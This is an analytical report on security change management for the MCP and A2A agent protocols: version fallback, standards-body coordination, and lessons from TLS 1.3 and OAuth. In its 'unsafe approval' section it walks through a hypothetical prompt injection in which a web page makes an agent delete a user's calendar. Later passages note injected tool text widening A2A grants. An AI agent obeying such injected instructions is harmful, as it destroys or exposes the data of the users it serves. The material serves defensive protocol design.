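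SEP-2484 allows authors to exclude requirements about what a client displays or how it works internally from the test suite. The suite can therefore check servers and logins well, but it leaves the host's decisions about individual calls mostly untested. A proposal can also become final before any official SDK supports it, according to Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*.

### An unsafe approval feature

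To see how these rules would work together, suppose the July 2026 revision had an optional feature called standing approval. After a user approved a call, the client would attach a note to later calls, and the server would skip its own confirmation question.

In December 2026 a researcher publishes an advisory because the note doesn't name a tool. Ana approves a new calendar entry, and a web page then injects an instruction to delete the whole calendar. Her client attaches the same note, and the server deletes the calendar without asking. The proposed fix, scoped approval, adds the tool's name and arguments to the note.

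The roadmap schedules the next release for 30 March 2027 and closes the review of proposals two and a half months earlier. The dates below assume the repair meets that deadline.

| Step | Emergency route | Ordinary route |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Review closes | Mid-January 2027 | Mid-January 2027 |
| New revision deprecates standing approval and adds the repair | 30 March 2027 | 30 March 2027 |
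| Minimum wait ends | 28 June 2027 | 30 March 2028 |
| First scheduled revision that can omit the feature | September 2027 | March or September 2028 |

The emergency route takes about nine months despite its ninety-day minimum, because removal must wait for a revision and MCP now plans one every six months. If the repair misses the January deadline, removal waits until March 2028 even on the emergency route. The maintainers could shorten the wait by publishing an extra revision. On the ordinary route, removal would be delayed another six months if the March 2028 release came out a day before the 30th.

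It is also unclear whether the emergency route would apply. Standing approval is optional, so a client can stop sending the notes and a server can ignore them. If the maintainers count switching the feature off as a mitigation in place, the twelve-month minimum still applies. Even so, switching it off is the best response for users, because it works on the day of the advisory and they only have to answer some extra questions. New permission features should be optional for this reason.

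### When a fallback loses protection

By late 2027, some programs in this example would support only old revisions, in which standing approval still works. Others would support only the new revision, which lacks standing approval, and many would support both. The March 2027 revision counts as old because deprecated features keep working. The table assumes that nobody has turned off standing approval.

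| | Server: old only | Server: both | Server: new only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client: old only | Unsafe | Unsafe | No connection |
| Client: both | Unsafe | Safe if the client requests the new revision | Safe |
| Client: new only | No connection | Safe | Safe |

Under Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), the client includes a protocol version in its request. If the server doesn't support that version, it must return an error listing the versions it does support, and the client should then retry with one of them. A server may deliberately not support a version it recognizes and leave it off the list, so the client can't tell whether a missing version was refused or the server hasn't been updated yet.

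Let *C* and *S* be the revisions that the client and the server support, and *U* the revisions that contain the unsafe feature. A fallback to the unsafe feature is impossible only if

*C* ∩ *S* ∩ *U* = ∅

Either side can guarantee this alone by dropping every revision in *U*, but it can then no longer connect to anyone who has not updated. GitLab's *MCP Server* issue reports one such failure, in which clients including Continue could not connect because they did not recognise the June 2025 revision that GitLab's server used. Complaints like this give server operators a good reason to keep accepting old revisions.

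The middle cell of the table is less safe than it looks, as the change from the 2025 revisions to the July one shows. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, from the official TypeScript SDK, describes three settings for a client:

- By default, the client uses the 2025 handshake and never tries the July revision.
- With `auto`, it tries the July revision and falls back if the server is older.
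- With a pinned version, it connects on that version or not at all.

The TypeScript SDK's web server accepts 2025 clients unless its developer configures it to reject them. A client and a server can therefore both run the latest TypeScript SDK and still communicate under the 2025 rules. According to its Model Context Protocol page, the official Python SDK defaults to `auto`, which is better for security. The TypeScript default avoids unexpected changes to existing programs, and the SDK's developers warn that `auto` can slow the startup of local servers.

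A client can also stay on the old rules because of a stored result. To save time, it may remember that a server is old. Under the specification, it should check again if that assumption later fails. But if the server has since added the July revision and still accepts old clients, the old rules still work, so the client never checks again. The TypeScript documentation advises developers to date stored results and discard them after a while.

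When a local server doesn't answer in time, the TypeScript client in `auto` mode assumes the server uses an older protocol version and falls back to it, so an overloaded computer could cause a downgrade. Over the web, the client treats a timeout as a failure and doesn't connect, so someone who can only block web traffic can't force a downgrade this way.

A client that falls back to an earlier revision can still apply the July login rules for clients, because the login happens before the client knows which revision the server supports.

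| July rule | Who applies it | After a fallback to a 2025 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Check `iss` | Client, if the authorization server sends it | Can remain in force |
| Keep credentials separate by issuer | Client | Can remain in force |
| Ask the user questions only in reply to a request | Server | No longer required, but the client can refuse other questions |
| Match headers to the message | Client sends them, server compares | Lost |

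Scoped approval would be lost as well, because the client has to write the more detailed note and the server has to read it. When possible, designers should prefer repairs that one side can apply alone.

### Removing sessions in one step

The maintainers adopted a policy of gradual removal in the same release in which they deleted sessions and the opening handshake without deprecating them first. They also deleted `ping`, the ability to resume a broken stream, and a notification introduced only eight months earlier. SEP-2596 cites an earlier abrupt change as a reason for having a policy. The maintainers had added support for sending several messages in one batch in March 2025 and removed it in June.

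The maintainers argue that a stateless design needed a clean break, and that they don't intend such breaks to be the norm. The timing also helps explain the inconsistency, since the Model Context Protocol's list of proposals shows that the proposal to make MCP stateless dates from June 2025 and the lifecycle policy from April 2026. Keeping sessions for another year would have forced new servers to maintain the shared storage that the redesign was meant to eliminate.

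This defence is reasonable, but the break did not end the use of sessions. SDKs now support both designs, so the overlap exists in the software instead of the specification. Inside Java (2026), a site by Oracle's Java team, recommends that Java servers also support both designs to avoid disrupting existing users. The overlap in the software has no earliest end date, which an overlap written into the specification would have had.

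SEP-2596 does not settle how long a Tier 1 SDK must support each revision. If an SDK supports only the newest, a developer who updates rarely could go from a version that predates a deprecation straight to one without the feature, without ever seeing the deprecation warning. The policy suggests supporting every revision from at least the past twelve months. That would solve this problem, but it would also keep an unsafe revision available for fallback throughout that time. An exception for revisions with known security flaws would reduce that risk.

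The policy lists three more open questions. The maintainers have no shared data on which features people use, so their only evidence that a feature is rarely used is what SDK maintainers tell them. They have not decided whether experimental features should have a shorter wait. MCP's messages also carry no deprecation warning, so developers who neither use an official SDK nor read the changelog get no notice.

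### Adoption since July

Among the main SDKs, those for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new revision on the day of its release, and the Rust SDK supported it in beta. The official Ruby SDK has since reached Tier 1 and passes all conformance tests for both revisions it was scored on, according to the Model Context Protocol's blog. On release day, AWS and Cloudflare announced support in their products, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) said that support was still rolling out across Claude.

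Anthropic also reported that monthly SDK downloads had quadrupled during the year. Download counts do not measure how many connections use the July rules, especially since a newly downloaded TypeScript client still opens connections with the 2025 handshake by default.

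## Many bodies, several protocols: coordinating security changes

MCP's policy for retiring features covers only MCP. An agent that receives a task over A2A and completes it with MCP tools also depends on A2A's rules, the login standards that both protocols use, and the software that connects them. Different groups maintain these, and none can order the others to make a change.

### Who decides what

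The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, with MCP among its first projects, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A share a foundation but have separate rule-making bodies. Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation* describes a Governing Board, which handles strategy, budget and membership policy, and a Technical Committee, which approves and reviews projects. Neither writes MCP. Under MCP's governance rules, the Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to vote on proposals. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. Seats belong to individuals, not their employers. This small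 group could fix an MCP rule quickly, but it has no authority over A2A, which has its own Technical Steering Committee.

The Coalition for Secure AI works under OASIS, an industry standards body, but its MCP paper is guidance, not an OASIS standard. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. In it, NIST invited comments on agent security and on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation, but set no requirements.

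The IETF maintains OAuth and other standards that MCP relies on. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes two of the IETF's newer groups. One is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, and the other is developing cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites. Neither covers tool permissions, and the second group's charter explicitly excludes interfaces between agents. At W3C, which sets web standards, an AI Agent Protocol Community Group met in October and November 2025 (W3C mailing-list index, *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject*, 2025). Community groups can publish reports but not W3C standards.

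| Body | Issued by December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's maintainers | Five revisions, tests and SDK tiers | Developers who claim to follow MCP |
| A2A's steering committee | Version 1.0, in March 2026 | Developers who claim to follow A2A |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Decisions on which projects to host | Its projects, on organisational matters |
| Coalition for Secure AI | A paper on MCP security | Nobody |
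| NIST | Consultations on agent security and identity | Nobody |
| IETF | Standards that MCP cites, such as those for OAuth | Protocols and products that adopt them |
| W3C | Community group discussions | Nobody |

Even the rules in the first two rows are voluntary. MCP's maintainers can move an official SDK to a lower tier, but they have no similar power over a company whose chat program never asks users for approval.

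### Where fragmentation could come from

New protocols are the most visible source of the coordination problem. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists seven besides MCP and A2A, including three that share the initials ACP. Forrester analyst David Mooter told Branscombe that organisations were in a "land grab". The problem is somewhat smaller than the list suggests, because many of these protocols do different jobs. Agentic Resource Discovery, for example, helps agents find services, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol handles purchases. Flanagan also found less direct duplication between the IETF and W3C than she expected.

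Mergers reduce the number of protocols only slowly. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, according to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Branscombe still listed IBM's protocol 14 months later, and Zheng and colleagues still tested its software in 2026. Programs that never switched to A2A don't benefit from its security fixes.

Two clients can also use official SDKs for the same protocol and differ greatly in how they protect a login. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports an August 2026 audit of the official PHP SDK. Its server side passed all 67 conformance tests, but its client side passed only 10 of 50 and failed 38 of the 39 on login and authorisation. The developers had disclosed these gaps, and the SDK is in the lowest tier.

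A third source is the set of security designs that researchers propose separately from MCP's own process. SMCP and the Agent Identity Protocol are two examples, alongside AttestMCP and the signed tool definitions of ETDI. Each may improve security for its users, but a protection that needs both sides works only when both have chosen the same design. Suppose a share *a* of clients and of servers adopt some secure variant, spread evenly over *k* incompatible ones, with one variant per program. If clients and servers meet at random, the share of protected connections is

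*k* × (*a*/*k*)² = *a*²/*k*

If 30% of clients and servers adopt a protection that works only when both ends use the same variant, and connections are random, then 9% of connections are protected when there is one variant and 3% when adopters split evenly among three. Real connections are not random, since a company that runs both ends can choose one design for both, but the open ecosystem MCP is meant to serve is closer to random.

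*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, October 2026) shows how much such a variant can require of its users. In its design, each agent has an identifier recorded on a shared ledger and short-lived credentials for a single task. Both agents prove their identity before either reads a message. If monitoring software flags an agent as possibly compromised, it can revoke all that agent's credentials, but the revocation takes effect immediately only if the other agents check the ledger. An ordinary A2A agent has none of these credentials, so a protected agent would have to refuse it or accept a less secure connection.

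The design also allows for quantum computers, which could break today's signatures. Signatures from one replacement family take 2,420 to 4,627 bytes each, compared with 64 for a common current type, and a connection needs several. Budzyn and colleagues expect this to be a burden on slow links, such as those used by drones, and suggest more compact alternatives. Signatures would help trace which agent forwarded an injected instruction but would not stop the next model from following it.

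Some projects avoid the coordination problem by covering less. Agent Name Service, which joined the Linux Foundation in November, ties each agent to an internet domain that its operator controls. It gives every version of an agent a separate name, which could help a client notice that an approved agent has changed. The system that receives a request decides what the agent may do, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. MCP and A2A could both use such a service without agreeing on anything else.

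### Five remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| One steward | No single company controls the protocol | Separate projects can still adopt conflicting rules |
| Small core with negotiated extensions | Developers can test a protection before everyone needs it | The protection disappears when one side lacks it |
| Mandatory security profile | Both sides can rely on the same protections | Programs that don't meet the profile can't connect |
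| Shared conformance tests | Different readings of a rule come to light | Someone has to write the tests, and they miss decisions inside the host |
| Contract for bridges | Limits survive the move between protocols | Both protocols need fields to carry them |

The first remedy is largely in place. A2A has more than 150 supporting organisations, including direct competitors, and the Agentic AI Foundation argues that these competitors will only work together under governance that none of them controls. That seems right, but the foundation also claims that the whole stack is "governed in the same way". This goes too far, because MCP's Lead Maintainers have a veto over MCP but not over the other protocols.

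MCP has also adopted the second remedy. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes an extension for companies called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. An administrator decides centrally which servers employees may use, and they get access when they log in, without a separate prompt for each server. This makes sense as an extension because companies with central IT departments need it but most home users don't. However, MCP doesn't require extensions for any SDK tier, so an SDK can reach the top tier without supporting this or any other security extension.

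A mandatory profile would make a chosen set of optional protections a condition for connecting. A profile for agents that make payments might require every login response to name its issuer, reject old revisions and compare tool definitions with the approved ones. If 30% of clients and 30% of servers complied, and they were again paired at random, only 9% of pairs could connect. That would be unacceptable for MCP as a whole, but a group of banks could accept it because they choose their partners and can set them a deadline to comply.

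Shared tests take less work, and MCP's maintainers have seen the need for them. They write in their conformance proposal that tests written late sometimes reveal that two "compliant" SDKs disagree. The top SDK tier requires a 100% pass rate and the second requires 80%, but the rate excludes disputed tests, tests for experimental features, and tests for older versions unless the SDK claims to support them. Under MCP's rules, an SDK that violates a SHOULD gets a warning, not a failure. Many of the protections for individual tool calls are SHOULDs, so a perfect score is little evidence that an SDK implements them.

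The tiers also set deadlines for repairs. Maintainers of a top-tier SDK must fix a critical bug within seven days, and any security flaw with a severity score of 7.0 or more counts as critical. The rule doesn't specify a version of the scoring system. The three flaws in Anthropic's Git server all scored above 7.0 under version 3 and below 7.0 under version 4, so the choice of version could determine whether a similar flaw in an SDK is subject to the deadline.

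Tests for one protocol cannot show what happens to a message that crosses into another. The missing owner for that step is the reason for a contract that every bridge would have to meet. For a message *m* that enters the bridge and the resulting message *m*′ that leaves it, a minimal version would require

label(*m*) ⊆ label(*m*′)

authority(*m*′) ⊆ authority(*m*)

user(*m*′) = user(*m*)

or in words: the bridge keeps every warning about untrusted or secret content, adds no authority, and preserves the identity of the person who started the task. In the trace that Zheng and colleagues found, injected text from an MCP tool led to a wider grant in A2A. The second condition forbids that grant, and the first would let the receiving agent recognise the text as untrusted. Multi-CaMeL already keeps such labels between agents under its own control, but neither MCP nor A2A has a standard field for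 them.

At an IETF meeting in July, Justin Richer pointed out that crossing a boundary often expands rights within a limited scope (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, 2026, draft). For example, a hotel's agent can write to the hotel's booking system, but the customer's travel agent cannot. A workable contract would therefore restrict only authority over the user's own data and accounts, and leave each company to manage its own systems.

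### Standardise now or wait

That meeting, held in Vienna, was about whether the IETF should start a working group on agent communication. The main proposal was a session layer, software that would keep track of an interaction involving several agents and a mixture of text, audio and video. It would sit between protocols such as MCP and the network. The chairs asked for a show of hands on eight questions, including these:

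| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 |
| Form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 |
| Willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 |
| Willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 |

The votes were not binding, and the chairs took the question of scope to a mailing list. The participants clearly wanted a group, but not for the work described. The last two rows are also worrying, because three times as many people offered to write or review documents as to build the software.

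Suhas Nandakumar argued for acting early because there are already dozens of agent frameworks, each with its own way of sending messages, so developers write custom connections between them. Connecting every pair of *n* frameworks takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections, or 276 for 24 frameworks, while a common protocol needs one adapter per framework. Every custom connection is another place where a permission can be lost. Cullen Jennings added that the IETF's rigour on security was a reason to do the work there, although he thought some uses might not be possible with reasonable security today.

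On the other side, Stephen Farrell was concerned that the authorisation information passed between agents is very complicated and that nobody has shown it can be handled safely. He suggested letting others build a working example first, then filling the gaps. Grace Rachmany said that what the proponents called fragmentation could also be early experimentation. Santosh Pallagatti asked why MCP and A2A developers would rebuild their software on a new session layer when both protocols already handle context at scale.

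MCP's history is an argument for waiting to standardize. Five days after the meeting, its maintainers released the revision that removed sessions. A standard written a year earlier might have locked in a design that MCP's developers were about to abandon. Jonathan Rosenberg concluded instead that MCP's trouble with sessions showed the need for a common solution.

Early standards make more sense for some parts of an agent system than for others. Logins, proof of identity and version numbers are precisely defined and have been used for decades, and incompatible versions of them bring little benefit. Researchers are still finding flaws in each other's designs for labels on untrusted text and rules for delegation, so competition between those designs is worth the incompatibility for now. The proposal in the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* is fairly cautious here, because it leaves changes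 to existing IETF protocols to the groups that already maintain them.

Brian Trammell suggested at the meeting that the group could define what a context identifier means, for use in A2A and elsewhere, which would help even without a new protocol. Ted Hardie argued separately that a token that identifies a message as part of a certain mission should not also authorise an action. An A2A server makes this mistake when it returns another client's conversation to anyone who knows its `contextId`. A short shared definition, with an owner for each context, would fix the flaw that Lotfi and colleagues found and could apply to the identifiers that MCP servers now return.

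### TLS 1.3: proofs before release, trouble on the network

TLS encrypts most web traffic. For its earlier versions, engineers generally published a standard, researchers then found attacks, and the engineers issued repairs. But while the IETF was developing version 1.3 between 2014 and 2018, several academic teams analysed the drafts as they appeared.

In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues modelled the tenth draft of TLS 1.3 in Tamarin, the prover that Jiang and colleagues later used on agent payments. Their model included a planned feature that let a client prove its identity after the connection had started. They found that a dishonest server could pass a client's signature on to an honest server and impersonate the client there, because the signature did not cover enough of the exchange to tie it to one connection. The designers made the signature cover more of the exchange, which didn't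 break anyone's software because the feature was still a proposal.

Deployment was harder. A TLS client used to state the newest version it supported, and the server was supposed to answer with the newest version that both supported. Some servers and network devices instead dropped any connection with an unfamiliar version number. When Google turned on TLS 1.3 in its Chrome browser in 2017, it had to turn it off again because a widely used web proxy broke the connections. The final design works around such equipment:

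1. The client puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field and lists the versions it really supports in a new extension.
2. The server's reply also looks like TLS 1.2, and the two sides exchange dummy messages that have no function in TLS 1.3.
3. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 is left to use TLS 1.2, it ends a random value in its reply with eight fixed bytes. A client that offered TLS 1.3 recognises them as a sign of tampering and stops.

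MCP could copy TLS 1.3's early analysis, but it has less time. TLS 1.3 took four years, while MCP's maintainers published five revisions in 20 months. Zheng and colleagues' analysis of MCP covers the November 2025 revision. The latest revision went from release candidate in May 2026 to final text in July. In two months, researchers could realistically check a new login or delegation rule, but probably not a redesign of the whole protocol.

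Network equipment may cause more trouble for MCP than for TLS. TLS 1.3 hides more of its messages from devices along the way than earlier versions did, whereas MCP now copies the tool's name into a header so that gateways can read it. Companies will write security rules that depend on those headers, and a later revision that changes the headers could break the rules. Making the new version look like an old one would be a poor solution, because a gateway that misread a message might allow a call to a tool it should block.

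Google's engineers introduced a practice for TLS called GREASE, in which clients sometimes include meaningless version numbers and extensions that a correct server ignores. A faulty server then fails immediately, while its developers can still fix it easily, rather than years later when a real new version arrives. MCP's conformance suite could send invented extension names for the same purpose.

The third part of the TLS workaround matters less for MCP on the web because messages there normally travel inside TLS, so a network attacker cannot alter the list of supported versions. A fallback is more likely to come from cautious SDK defaults or old software.

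### OAuth: ten years from attack to rule

The IETF published OAuth 2.0 in 2012, and companies had used it widely for years before Daniel Fett, Ralf Küsters and Guido Schmitz published *A Comprehensive Formal Security Analysis of OAuth 2.0* in 2016. They used a detailed mathematical model of the web that included browsers, redirects and dishonest websites. When they tried to prove that OAuth kept accounts secure, they found four attacks that made the proof fail. In one of these, the mix-up attack, a client sends an honest company's login code to an attacker. The proof succeeded after they added fixes for all four attacks.

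| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2012 | The IETF publishes OAuth 2.0 |
| 2016 | Fett, Küsters and Schmitz describe the mix-up attack |
| 2022 | RFC 9207 defines the `iss` field, which names the issuer of a login response |
| March 2025 | MCP adopts a login framework based on OAuth |
| July 2026 | MCP requires clients to check `iss` when it is present |
| August 2026 | The official PHP kit still lists issuer validation among its missing client features |

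Fett, who helped find the attack, also co-wrote RFC 9207. The fix still took six years to become its own standard and another four to reach MCP. For 16 months of that time, MCP had a login framework without the fix.

The attack is more relevant to MCP than it was to many early OAuth applications because it requires a client that deals with several authorization servers, at least one of them dishonest. Unlike an application with a single "log in with" button, an MCP client often meets that condition, because it connects to servers its developer has never heard of, and each can refer it to a different authorization server.

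MCP's designers had another defence to choose from. A client can use a separate return address for each authorization server, so that the address shows where a response should have come from. According to the Model Context Protocol, this is impossible with the registration method that MCP recommends and expensive with the older one. They chose `iss` instead and made allowance for servers that don't send it yet. An authorization server can advertise in its public settings that it includes the field, and under the rules of the Model Context Protocol the client's behaviour depends on this:

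| Server advertises `iss` | `iss` in the response | What the client does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Present | Compares it with the recorded issuer |
| Yes | Missing | Stops |
| No | Present | Compares it anyway |
| No | Missing | Continues |

The third row covers servers that start sending the field before they update their settings. The user is exposed only in the last row. The design is a good pattern for tightening a rule in a protocol already in use, because each company that adopts the field protects its own users without waiting for the others.

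### Messages that a model interprets

The OAuth precedent applies almost completely to MCP's logins, because no language model takes part in them. The client compares `iss` with its record character by character, so an attacker cannot use persuasive text to make it accept the wrong issuer. Version numbers, signatures and gateway headers are also checked without a language model. Proofs about these parts stay valid when a company replaces its model.

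The TLS and OAuth proofs assume that an honest program responds to each message in a fixed way. This assumption may not hold for tool results and the text of A2A messages, because a model may respond differently to the same sentence after an update or a change elsewhere in its context. An instruction hidden in a web page also has no equivalent of `iss`. A signature can confirm which server sent the page, but an honest server can still fetch and send a page that contains such an instruction.

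A proof can still cover only the checks around the model and make no assumptions about its output, as the work on LLMbda does. Protocol designers can help by keeping security decisions out of the text that the model reads and writes. MCP recently did the opposite in one respect by having the model handle the identifiers that replaced sessions. Jaiswal considers this better than hidden session data because the model can reason about the identifiers and pass them between steps. That is useful, but injected text can cause the model to use the wrong identifier or send one to a stranger, so a server has to check the caller's login separately, as an OAuth client checks the issuer without relying on a model.
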